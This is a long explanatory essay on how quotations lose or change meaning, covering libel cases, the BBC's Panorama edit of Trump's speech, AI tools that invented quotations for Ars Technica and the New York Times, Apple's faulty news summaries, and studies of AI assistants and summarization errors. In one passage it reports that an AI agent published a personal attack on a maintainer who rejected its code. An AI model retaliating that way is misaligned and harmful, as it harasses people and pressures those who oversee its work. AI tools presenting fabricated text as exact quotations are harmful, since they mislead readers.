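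The trial judge dismissed Price's claim, ruling that the clip was substantially true. Price was rich. He owned a $4.6 million house and a Rolls-Royce, wore an $8,500 watch and traveled in his church's Gulfstream jet. He preached that God rewards believers with prosperity and had talked about his own prosperity on other occasions.

When the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal in *Price v. Stossel* (2010), Judge Mary Schroeder explained why it was wrong to compare a quotation with the facts of the speaker's life. The trial judge had relied on a case about a website that called a political candidate a "Dead Beat Dad" who owed his family thousands. The website made that accusation in its own voice, so the court in that case compared it with the facts of the candidate's life. A quotation is a claim about what somebody said, so it has to be compared with the speaker's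 words in the setting in which he spoke them.

The Supreme Court had said in Masson's case that an exact quotation "out of context can distort meaning," but most of the quotations it judged contained altered words. Schroeder applied the same test to an unaltered clip. Price had said nothing about his own wealth in the sermon, but in the broadcast he appeared to brag about it. That was a material change in meaning, and she thought video made it more serious because viewers could see and hear him say it.

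Two obvious checks would have missed the error in the clip. A transcript of the broadcast matches the sermon word for word, and a fact-checker who looked into Price's finances would have found a mansion and a jet roughly as the clip described them, even if there was no yacht. To find the error, an editor would have to go back through the sermon to the point where Price introduces his character. The clip's three sentences give no sign that such a point exists or how far back it might be.

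The decision addressed only falsity, the one question on which ABC had asked for dismissal. ABC had limited its request partly to avoid handing over evidence about its intentions, and it kept its other defenses for later. Schroeder took no position on whether Price could show intent or harm. ABC argued that she had misread the Masson decision, but the full court declined to rehear the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

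Price also claimed that the report as a whole implied he was dishonest. He lost that claim because the implication was too vague. The court could compare a clip with a sermon, but it had no similar way to test the impression left by seven minutes of television. A report that misleads by its overall balance is therefore harder to challenge than one that contains a bad quotation.

### Twelve seconds of a seventy-minute speech

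On October 28, 2024, about a week before the U.S. presidential election, the BBC's current-affairs program *Panorama* broadcast *Trump: A Second Chance?*, made by the independent company October Films. The film included a clip from Donald Trump's speech of January 6, 2021, given shortly before a crowd of his supporters stormed the Capitol. Viewers heard him say "We're going to walk down to the Capitol ..." followed directly by "And we fight. We fight like hell."

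The law professor Jonathan Turley (2026), in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, prints the clip beside the passages it came from. In the first passage, Trump said the crowd would walk to the Capitol to "cheer on our brave senators and congressmen and women." He spoke the words about fighting fifty-five minutes later, after saying that something was "really wrong." The film left out the speech's line about marching to the Capitol "peacefully and patriotically." According to Turley's transcript, even the clip's first sentence is rearranged, because Trump said "I'll be there with you" before he mentioned the Capitol.

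Joining the passages changed what the "And" in "And we fight" referred back to. In the speech, it continued a thought about something being wrong, but in the clip it continued the plan to walk to the Capitol, so fighting sounded like what the crowd would do there.

The speech was public and recorded, so anyone could have checked the clip against it. But the scandal broke only a year later, when a memo by Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee, leaked to the press. Roberts reports in *Donald Trump's Reputation 'Probably' Not Tarnished By Panorama Edit, UK MPs Told* that Prescott told members of Parliament that managers "did not accept there was a problem" with the program. The BBC received more than 500 complaints about the film in the week or so after the memo came out. Most viewers seem to have trusted the clip until someone told them about the cut.

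The BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned in November 2025. The next day its chair, Samir Shah, apologized for an "error of judgement" in a letter to Parliament that the BBC published in full. According to The Independent, Shah later said the edit had contributed to Davie's decision to resign but was not the only reason.

The BBC also published a correction, which Press Gazette's *BBC apologises but doesn't offer compensation to Trump over Panorama edit* reproduces. The BBC acknowledged that the edit "unintentionally created the impression" that viewers were watching one continuous section of the speech, and that it gave the "mistaken impression" that Trump had called directly for violence. The BBC promised not to show the program again in that form.

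A visible break, such as a flash of white or a line of narration, would have fixed the first error but perhaps not the second. Viewers who knew that the clip joined two parts of the speech could still have assumed that the parts belonged together, since an editor had put them side by side. Similarly, an ellipsis in print shows readers that words are missing but not whether those words mattered.

In its letter to Trump's lawyers, the BBC denied any intention to mislead and said the editors had made the cut to shorten a long speech, DW reported. Any report of a seventy-minute speech has to shorten it, but the editors could have done so without joining the two passages. They could have used twelve seconds from one passage, or shown both with a narrator saying that almost an hour separated them.

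### The lawsuit in Florida

Trump sued the BBC for $10 billion in a federal court in Florida in December 2025. He also told reporters that the BBC had used AI to put words in his mouth. Sanders (2026) notes in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition* that this was false. The words were all Trump's own, and the editors changed their meaning with only a cut.

The BBC has argued that the film did Trump no harm and that its makers did not act with "actual malice." In libel law, this means publishing a statement while knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was, whether or not the publisher felt spite. Public figures in the United States must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. In a filing quoted in Insurance Journal's *BBC Defends Documentary Targeted by Trump in $10 Billion Suit* (2026), the BBC's lawyers wrote that the clip took up less than fifteen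 seconds of a balanced, hour-long film. Having accurate material around a bad quotation is a weak defense on its own, at least in California, whose law governed both Masson's case and Price's. Courts there hold that a single sentence can be libelous even in a much longer text, though they accept that the rest of the text sometimes dilutes the harm.

The BBC's argument about harm is stronger. In its motion to dismiss, the BBC pointed out that many people had already accused Trump of inciting the riot, and that he won the election a week after the broadcast and carried Florida easily (Claims Journal, *BBC Asks Judge to Dismiss Trump $10 Billion Defamation Suit*, 2026). Even Prescott told Parliament that the edit had "probably not" damaged Trump's reputation.

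The BBC has also said that Trump "must prove that he did not foment or incite" the riot. Its view of the speech has some support. According to Inforrm (2025), a media-law blog, a federal judge ruled in 2022 that people suing Trump had a plausible claim that the speech incited the crowd. But this defense resembles the one that failed in Price's case. It compares the clip with what Trump did that day, but the clip was also presented as a record of what he said. A viewer who thinks Trump was responsible for the riot can still want to know that he never spoke those sentences together. The Florida court may disagree, since it does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit.

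On November 10, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz, a Trump appointee, let Trump's libel claim against the BBC go ahead. According to the Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026), he dismissed a second claim, under Florida's law on unfair business practices, and did not rule on whether the BBC had committed libel. At this stage Trump only had to make plausible allegations.

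Kuntz was not persuaded that the cut was ordinary editing meant to "condense a seventy-minute-long speech into twelve seconds." He called it "not trimming around the edges but creating something different." He also treated the fifty-five-minute gap between the two sentences as evidence about the editors' state of mind, reasoning that whoever joined them plausibly "knew or should have known" that the result was untrue. "Should have known" describes carelessness, which the Supreme Court said in Masson's case is not enough, so Trump will need stronger proof at trial.

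The BBC said it was surprised by the ruling and remained confident in its position. A week later, Kuntz gave Trump until January 22, 2027, to answer the BBC's questions under oath. Sanders gives May 3, 2027, as the trial date, while EconoTimes' *Trump's BBC Defamation Case Gets a New Deposition Deadline* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that both sides must be ready for trial by that date.

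### What editors owe the speaker

To win a libel case, a public figure must show that a quotation is false, that it harms their reputation, and that the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was. The second Masson jury found that one quotation was false and defamatory, but Malcolm still owed Masson nothing. ABC and the BBC apologized for their clips but denied libel. A broadcaster can apologize for misleading viewers without admitting recklessness or harm.

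Press codes are stricter than libel law, and they apply whether or not anyone suffers harm. The Associated Press tells its journalists never to alter quotations, even to correct minor grammatical mistakes, and to be extremely cautious about using an ellipsis to remove a slip of the tongue. *The New York Times* also forbids cleaning up quotations and tells its writers to paraphrase awkward speech instead. Reuters lets its reporters delete a redundant word or clause if the meaning stays the same, and warns them that selective quotation can be unbalanced. These rules are close to Justice White's position.

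Price's clip would not have broken a rule about wording, so a code also has to cover context. The Society of Professional Journalists tells its members never to deliberately distort facts or context, including visual information. In Britain, the broadcasting regulator Ofcom requires edited programs to represent people's contributions fairly. Both rules can apply even when an edit changes no words. But the American rule covers only deliberate distortion, and both ABC and the BBC said they had misled viewers by mistake.

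In practice, journalists alter quotations more freely than the codes allow. According to a New York Law Journal column on the Masson ruling, most journalists change quotations "a great deal of the time," without any ill will. The American Journalism Review reported that some journalists were content with the ruling because it protected deliberate changes that leave the meaning intact.

The communication researcher Matthew McGlone uses the word *contextomy* for excerpting someone's words in a way that distorts what they meant. The writer Milton Mayer coined it in the 1960s to describe how the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* quoted the Talmud. In a milder example from film advertising, posters for the thriller *Seven* (1995) accurately quoted a critic's phrase, "a small masterpiece," but presented it as praise for the whole film when he was describing only the opening credits.

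Newspapers usually advise reporters to paraphrase when an exact quotation would be awkward, which avoids presenting altered words as the speaker's own. Paraphrasing would have spared Malcolm most of her trouble, but it would not have helped Stossel, who believed that Price was describing his own life and would have paraphrased him just as wrongly. A paraphrase is also harder to check, because readers can't find the original sentence by searching for matching words.

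## News summaries and quotations produced by AI tools

Newspapers that tell reporters to paraphrase awkward quotations assume that the reporter knows the speaker's exact words, but a reporter who gets those words from an AI tool may not. In early 2026, the technology site *Ars Technica* and *The New York Times* each published sentences written by a model as if they were direct quotations. Both reporters had used AI tools to find out what someone had said, and neither is known to have asked a model to write the article.

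### A paraphrase in the reporter's notes

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, and a post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website. He described the episode on his blog, and Ars Technica covered it on February 13 in an article that quoted the blog at several points.

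Shambaugh had not written the quoted sentences. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reprints one of them, which attributes to him the warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace." Nothing like it appears in his post, and Ars Technica had never contacted him.

Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter and one of the article's two authors, took the blame in a statement reprinted in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had been working from bed with a fever, adding material from the blog to an existing draft. He first tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, meant to extract "relevant verbatim source material" for his outline. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment. Edwards pasted the text into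 ChatGPT to find out why and came away with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. He put it in his notes and then in the article without checking it against the blog.

So the paraphrase became a quotation somewhere between the ChatGPT window and the outline. Edwards doesn't say who supplied the quotation marks. ChatGPT may have presented its own sentences as Shambaugh's, or Edwards may have pasted what ChatGPT offered as a paraphrase into an outline meant to contain only verbatim quotations. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) attributes the error to "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool," which suggests the first. Software that checks a model's output for false quotations would help in the first case, but only a check of the finished draft would help in the second.

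In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the model could not open his blog, which blocks AI agents, and so made up plausible quotations. Edwards's account, if accurate, rules this out, because the model had the full text in its input and the reporter still ended up with inaccurate quotations.

A search of the blog would have exposed the error in seconds, because the post was only a couple of pages long and contains none of the invented sentences. Checking whether the quotations sounded like Shambaugh would have helped much less. In another invented quotation, he says that AI agents can research people and publish narratives about them at scale. He makes a similar point in his follow-up post, but there he writes of agents "posting defamatory rants on the open internet." The invented version is a fair but bland account of his concern, and an editor who checked it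 against his known opinions would probably have approved it.

Shambaugh noticed the false quotations, as did readers, including some in the site's own forum. 404 Media reports that the article went offline that same Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to Sunday, when the site formally retracted the article. Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month.

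### A summary labeled as a transcript

On April 14, 2026, the *Times*'s Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had secured a majority government. Several Conservative members of Parliament had switched to Carney's Liberals, and the article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, attacking them in a March speech. He supposedly said that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign that night and run in a by-election the next day.

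The following day, a reader called Iris replied to the reporter's post about the article on the social network Bluesky. She had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the remark. The *Times* corrected the article on May 1, more than two weeks later. Its spokesperson explained the delay by saying that the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly (Cyca, 2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*). By then the quotation had also run in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

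According to the spokesperson, the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with "purported transcribed quotes" from it, one of which was a summary presented as a transcript. The summary became a quotation inside the tool, before the reporter saw any text. Edwards might have recognized that he was reading a paraphrase, since he had asked ChatGPT a question about the post, but Stevis-Gridneff received words already labeled as the speaker's own.

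The source was a video, so somebody had to listen to it or have software transcribe it before a text search could catch this. But the tool had supplied the link, so the reporter only had to find one sentence in one recording. Iris had the harder task of establishing that Poilievre had not said it in any speech that month. Cyca, an editor and reporter, says journalists already use automatic transcripts from software such as Otter to find the right place in a recording, then write out the words by hand.

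The replacement quotation comes from a speech in April, in which Poilievre gave it as his "personal opinion" that when a member switches parties, constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out." He was proposing a new power for voters, whereas in the invented remark he demands that the defectors quit at once. The correction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, adds that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats in that speech. The alteration easily meets the U.S. Supreme Court's test of a material change in meaning.

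This may not be the speech the tool summarized, though. The original article pointed to March, and the correction describes the invented remark only as a summary of Poilievre's "views about Canadian politics." If the tool drew on several speeches, or on news reports about them, there may be no single passage that it misquoted. Removing the quotation marks would then not have been enough, because a paraphrase that attributes to a politician a demand he never made is also wrong.

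Both newsrooms had policies on AI. Ars Technica forbids publishing AI-generated material unless it is labeled and shown as a demonstration. The *Times* requires that any use of generative AI begin with information its journalists have vetted, and that editors review the result. Such rules fit the more familiar case where a writer submits machine-written copy. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026) describes several incidents of this kind, including columns by authors who did not exist. But a reporter who uses a model only for research can easily feel that the rule on AI writing doesn't apply. Edwards stressed in his apology that humans had written the article's text. A narrower rule that anything inside quotation marks must come from the source, not from a model's output, would have stopped both errors.

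### Apple's notification summaries

In the winter of 2024–25, news organizations found that iPhones were displaying summaries under their names that they had neither written nor seen. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had condensed several alerts from one app into a single line. Four of these summaries were wrong, according to the BBC News articles *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* and *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*.

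| Summary on the phone | What the news organization had reported |
|---|---|
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Mangione was under arrest, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson; he had not shot himself |
| "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest |
| "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | The darts player had won his semi-final; the final was still to come |
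| "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Apparently a story about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva |

The first case became the best known, but outsiders can't reconstruct it because, as The Verge's *Apple’s AI summary mangled a BBC headline about Luigi Mangione* (2024) points out, the BBC's report did not give the original wording of the alert. The second and third are easier to follow. Both summaries keep the person and the kind of event but omit the word for the stage it had reached, "warrant" in one case and "semi-final" in the other. The fourth summary attaches one man's story to another man's name.

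Headlines are hard to shorten because an editor has already shortened them. A summary of the inspector's letter about the old bridge can safely drop details such as the rust. A headline of ten or twelve words has few such details, so cutting it to four is likely to remove something essential. The feature summarized the other items in the faulty alerts correctly, including one about a police raid in South Korea.

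The summaries had no quotation marks, but they appeared beside the logo of the app that had sent the alerts, so a reader would naturally take them for the BBC's own words. Much like Masson, the BBC had somebody else's interpretation presented as its own statement. It was less able to object than Masson because its editors had no public text to read. The BBC thought most summaries were probably unique, since each phone condenses whatever mix of alerts has arrived. The errors came to light through screenshots from people who recognized them, such as the journalist at the investigative site ProPublica who spotted the line about Netanyahu.

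The BBC complained in December 2024. Apple responded in January by promising an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary. Critics said that labeling false headlines was not enough, and later that month Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports. The feature stayed on in other apps, but summaries now appeared in italics, the settings page warned of possible errors, and users could turn summaries off for a single app from the lock screen, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*.

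Apple's AI news summaries returned with iOS 26 in September 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, users see a warning in red text that the summaries may contain errors when they first enable them, and each summary of a news alert carries the footer "Summarized by Apple Intelligence." The article's writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all his apps but could not recall any since the feature returned, and he had found no new public complaints. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the earlier errors surfaced only when someone took a screenshot and Apple had said little about what it changed.

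The footer corrects the attribution by making clear that the BBC did not write the line, much as removing the quotation marks would have done for Malcolm. But readers still have to open the article to learn whether Littler has won, which is the step the summary was meant to save them. A better safeguard would compare each summary with the alert before showing it. The alert is a single sentence already on the phone, so, unlike in most cases, there would be very little text to check against.

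### Three thousand answers about the news

Individual mistakes do not show how often AI tools misreport the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, was one of the largest attempts to measure this across countries. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages.

The organizers drew 30 questions from audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, first asking the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Some broadcasters added questions of local interest. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the local ones, without being told which assistant had written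 them. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues with accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

Forty-five percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Thirty-one percent had a significant sourcing problem, such as citing a page that did not support the claim or giving no link. Twenty percent had a significant accuracy problem.

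The 45% figure is easy to misreport. It includes answers that are entirely correct but lack a link, so it does not mean that the assistants were wrong almost half the time. Gemini also raises the total, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15% to 24% for the other three. Rates of accuracy problems were similar across all four, at 18% to 22%. A better measure of faithfulness is that 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's reporting misrepresented it with a significant inaccuracy.

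### Separate scores for quotations and context

The study scored direct quotations separately. Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained at least one direct quotation, and 12% of those had a significant problem with quotation accuracy. Graders found lesser problems in another 28%. They rated 583 answers, or 55% of those with quotations, as free of quotation problems. The percentages count answers rather than quotations, so an answer with one invented quotation and four accurate ones counts as a failure.

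Context had its own score too. Journalists asked whether an answer gave a non-expert enough information, and enough of the relevant points of view, to understand the matter. Fourteen percent of all answers had a significant issue here. The two scores rank the assistants very differently:

| | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Direct quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% | 10% |
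| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 12% | 14% |

*Figures from EBU. The column on direct quotations covers only answers that contained one.*

Copilot had by far the fewest bad quotations but the most trouble with context. It also quoted least often, in 28% of its answers, compared with 46% for Perplexity. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought Copilot's answers were too short to explain complicated subjects. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a reason not to judge a system by its quotations alone. A developer could improve an assistant's quotation score by making it quote less and write shorter answers, but readers might end up worse informed.

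The graders also checked each quotation against its cited source but judged context by what a reader needed to know, so an answer could lose marks for leaving out something that its source had also left out. Some of what counts as context loss in this report went into other scores. When Copilot explained the American tariffs, it gave the White House's account of the calculation as fact, although several economists had rejected it. Dropping the words "according to the White House" removes a qualifier, but the study counts this as confusing opinion with fact. The 14% therefore doesn't measure how often assistants drop qualifiers.

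### How far the figures reach

These answers are eighteen months old. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced when the study appeared in October 2025, and newer models copy text much more reliably. The Ars Technica and *Times* cases show that news outlets were still publishing false quotations in the spring of 2026, but two cases don't show how often this happened.

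The BBC had run an earlier round of its own in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of BBC-graded answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant context problem fell from 22% to 13%. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell less, from 31% to 25%. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers, and the conditions differed. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the comparison may understate the progress. But it may also overstate it, because the organizers of the second round had to choose their questions further in advance, which left fewer of the fast-moving stories that assistants handle worst.

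The share of answers with significant issues depends heavily on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organizers chose the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something, not questions meant to trick the assistants. Another reasonable set of 30 could still have produced a noticeably higher or lower overall share.

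Many of the broadcasters also lifted their usual blocks on AI companies' access to their websites for the test, so an ordinary user at the time might have received an answer based on weaker sources. But the test also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting, which few people would do in the same way, and this request may have caused some mistakes. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not.

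Graders judge for themselves whether an issue is "significant," and broadcasters hold AI companies to a high standard. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to ChatGPT's phrase "positive steps in the fight against climate change" because some readers might consider the same steps inadequate or harmful. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience," where the source had suggested that he lacked "preparation." Many editors would accept both wordings. The share of answers with significant quotation problems ranged from 2% at one organization to 25% at another. Some of this variation may be due to small samples, since each organization graded only about 120 answers to the shared questions, or to the assistants performing worse in some languages, but EBU accepts that differences between graders probably contributed.

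The graders also worked for organizations that have a stake in the result. The study's recommendations are that regulators act and that AI companies give publishers more control over their material. Hiding the assistants' names protected against favoring one company over another, but not against being strict with all of them. Mixing in answers written by journalists on the same deadline would have provided a useful comparison. Without one, it is unclear how many "significant issues" the same graders would have found in ordinary news copy.

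The quotation figure still doesn't look badly wrong. Of the 128 answers with significant quotation errors, 87 misquoted the grader's own organization, so the grader could look up the original. Judging whether a quotation matches its source is also less subjective than judging whether an answer has enough context, so I expect another team of graders would agree with this one much more closely on quotations than on context.

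### The toolkit's categories

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), released with the study, catalogues the errors the graders found. It requires a quotation to give the exact words in the same order, attribute them to the right speaker, and clearly mark them as a quotation. Assistants broke these requirements in four ways.

The first type of error is the fabricated quotation. Gemini generated the claim that people described Viktor Orbán, then the Hungarian prime minister, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU," a phrase that does not appear in the source it cited.

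AI tools can alter a speaker's real words and still present them as a quotation. During a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, the head of their union said in a BBC report that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation." Under the heading "Key Quotes," Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions" of that size "without any compensation." It replaced almost every word with a near-synonym and removed the anger. In another answer, Perplexity changed the claim itself. The European Parliament had said that the criteria for joining the EU "are not up for negotiation," but in Perplexity's version Türkiye's criteria "remain unmet," which turns a statement of EU policy into a judgment on Türkiye.

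The third error is naming the wrong speaker or describing the speaker too vaguely. Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, called a minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair." ChatGPT attributed the words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited correctly named Svyrydenko. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of the U.S. vice president, JD Vance.

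The last of these is the reverse of what happened at the *Times*. In an answer that the American broadcaster NPR graded, Perplexity mixed direct quotations with paraphrase and left out the quotation marks, so readers could not tell them apart.

Software that compares strings would catch the first two errors if the quotation and the source are in the same language. It would miss the misattribution, because Svyrydenko's words match the article exactly. To find unmarked quotations, it would have to search the rest of the answer for long runs of words from the source.

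The toolkit lists three errors of context, one of which is leaving out a material fact. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. In the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both numbers in ChatGPT's sentence are correct, but a reader will conclude that climate change intensified about 11% of the events, when the researchers found that it had intensified 86% of those they could study.

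Another is leaving out a material point of view. Copilot cited an article based on a Czech radio debate between two people who disagreed, but reported only one side. The last category is irrelevant material, which does the most harm when it replaces the answer. ChatGPT produced a guide to restaurants in Kyiv when asked why eastern Germany votes for the far-right party AfD.

Neither list has a separate entry for a quotation that is exact, correctly attributed and still misleading. The quotation from Price's sermon would meet all three of the toolkit's requirements for quotations, since he did speak the words about the mansion and the yacht. A grader would have to record the problem under context, as a missing fact.

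In a similar case from the study, Gemini was asked in French whether Musk had given a Nazi salute. It quoted a Radio France comedy segment as evidence without saying that it was comedy. It also got the quotation slightly wrong, changing the tense of the verb and adding a "non, non" that is not in the transcript. A string comparison would have flagged these differences, but correcting them would still have left a comedian's joke presented as evidence of what Musk did.

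## Sentences copied exactly but cut from their surroundings

A comedian's joke quoted as evidence is an extreme case of text losing its context. Summarization researchers long treated lost context in copied text as a readability problem, and some automatic measures of faithfulness relied on the assumption that a copied sentence could not distort its source. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022).

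### Five errors in copied text

One study tested 16 summarization programs on 100 news articles from a standard test collection. The programs copied whole sentences or parts of sentences and kept them in their original order. Two annotators separately labeled each of the 1,600 summaries, then compared their answers. They found at least one of five types of error in 484 summaries, or 30.3%.

| Error | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
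|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different than it did in the source | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word refers to nothing in the summary, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word such as "but," or a piece of a sentence, attaches to the wrong neighbor and suggests a false connection | 1.1% |
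| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or piece of a sentence appears without the text it depends on | 10.7% |
| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

Summarization programs made several of these errors with a CNN article about Mount Everest. The article begins by saying that most climbers never reach the top, and continues, "But they do leave their trash. Thousands of pounds of it." The next sentence starts with "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to collect the trash. One program dropped the lines about trash, so "that" now refers to the climbers' failure to reach the top (incorrect coreference). Another program, which copied parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash," which implies that they died cleaning, when they had died trying to reach the summit (incorrect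 discourse). The BBC's clip of Trump had the same fault.

Incomplete coreference was the most common error and was often mild. One summary says that a California regulator fined the utility PG&E, then continues, "According to its website, PG&E has 5.4 million electric customers." "Its" could refer to either organization, but most readers will guess correctly and lose little if they don't.

The example of incomplete discourse contains a more serious error than the paper suggests. A summary of an article about newborn quintuplets ends with "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets." Zhang and colleagues point out that the summary leaves out "born in the U.S." But in the article, the sentence starts with "Early news reports said," and the next one explains that those reports were wrong, because quintuplet girls had been born in San Antonio in 1959. The summary therefore states as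 fact a claim that the article corrects.

The last category covers summaries in which every word refers to the right thing but the reader still comes away with a false belief. In one example, Molly Schuyler, who weighed 124 pounds, won a steak-eating contest against football players and pro wrestlers, but the program copied none of the sentences about her. Its summary describes the football players and wrestlers competing, a contest that "wasn't even close," and somebody eating more than 13 pounds, so a reader will assume that the big men won. This category depends most on judgment. The researchers counted a summary as misleading only if both annotators thought so, which left out another 70 that only one had marked.

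The 30% figure therefore includes both serious and minor errors. The two "incorrect" types, in which the summary says something the source does not support, affected at most about 5% of summaries. Earlier studies, which used narrower definitions, had found unfaithful content in 30% to 42% of abstractive summaries of articles from the same collection. Copying sentences reduced the risk of misrepresenting the source but did not eliminate it.

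The program with the fewest errors took the first three sentences of each article, which usually belong together. The two programs with the most errors chose the text whose wording overlapped most with a summary written by a person. They tended to pick sentences from the middle of the article, where words like "he" and "but" depend on what came before.

### Detecting the errors automatically

Zhang and colleagues then checked whether five existing measures gave worse scores to the summaries in which people had found errors. The best measure had a correlation of 0.37 with the annotators' judgments, and the other four ranged from −0.04 to 0.17, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. The correlations were low partly because some of these measures check a summary sentence by sentence, and a copied sentence always matches the source.

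Their own measure, ExtEval, reached 0.54 by adding up four checks:

1. Software works out what each "he" or "that" refers to, once in the source and once in the summary, and flags any that differ.
2. It flags a person or thing that the summary first mentions with a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man," if the source had introduced them earlier.
3. It flags a linking word such as "but" or "however" if the neighboring sentence it needs is missing, and a piece of a sentence if the piece before it is missing.
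4. It compares the average emotional tone of the summary with that of the source.

The first check was right in 28 of the 32 cases it flagged but missed more than half of the incorrect references that the annotators found. The third check relies on a short list of linking words that were common in the same test articles, so it might do worse on other texts. ExtEval as a whole hardly correlated with misleading information (a correlation of 0.04). A change of tone is a poor sign of misleading information, since the steak summary is about as cheerful as the article.

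Language models have since replaced most of these programs, but the errors remain. *InFi-Check* (2026), a dataset for testing fact-checking software, includes wrong pronouns and reversed logical links among the errors a checker should catch. Search systems that feed passages to a language model also copy text out of its surroundings, on a much larger scale than the old summarizers did.

### Rewriting a sentence to stand alone

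One remedy is to edit the copied sentence until it no longer needs its surroundings. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, defined this task, which is called *stand-alone rewriting* here because other papers use the word "decontextualization" for the damage rather than the repair. Given a sentence *s* and the sentences *c* that come before it, a rewrite *s′* is valid if

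1. a reader can interpret *s′* without any context, and
2. *s′* on its own has the same truth-conditional meaning as *s* has after *c*.

A sentence's truth-conditional meaning is what must be the case for it to be true. The paper's example comes from a Wikipedia article about Croatia at the soccer World Cup: "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final." The rewrite replaces "their" with "the Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup." Other permitted edits complete a partial name, add a time or place that the context implied, or delete a linking word such as "therefore."

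These edits would repair most of the coreference errors in the Everest and PG&E summaries. Deleting linking words is riskier because it hides gaps. When a summary starts with "But", the reader can at least tell that something is missing.

Choi and colleagues also deliberately left out anything that a sentence only implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and hears that its best result was reaching the final, the answer implies "no," but a valid rewrite does not have to preserve that implication. The same limit applies to the bridge inspector's letter. Rewriting "Your engineer thinks the bridge should close" as "The council's engineer thinks the old bridge should close" meets both conditions but still suggests that the inspector agreed, because the sentence's truth never depended on whether he did.

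Some sentences can't stand alone even after small edits. In the training data, annotators judged that 60% of sentences needed editing and could be fixed, 31% were already fine, and 9% were infeasible, often because they belonged to a story. The researchers used Wikipedia partly because a pilot study found that news and literature were much harder. Frederick Price's "I live in a 25-room mansion" would probably count as infeasible too, since no small edit could make clear that a preacher is speaking as an imaginary man. Quoting a longer excerpt is safer than rewriting a sentence like this.

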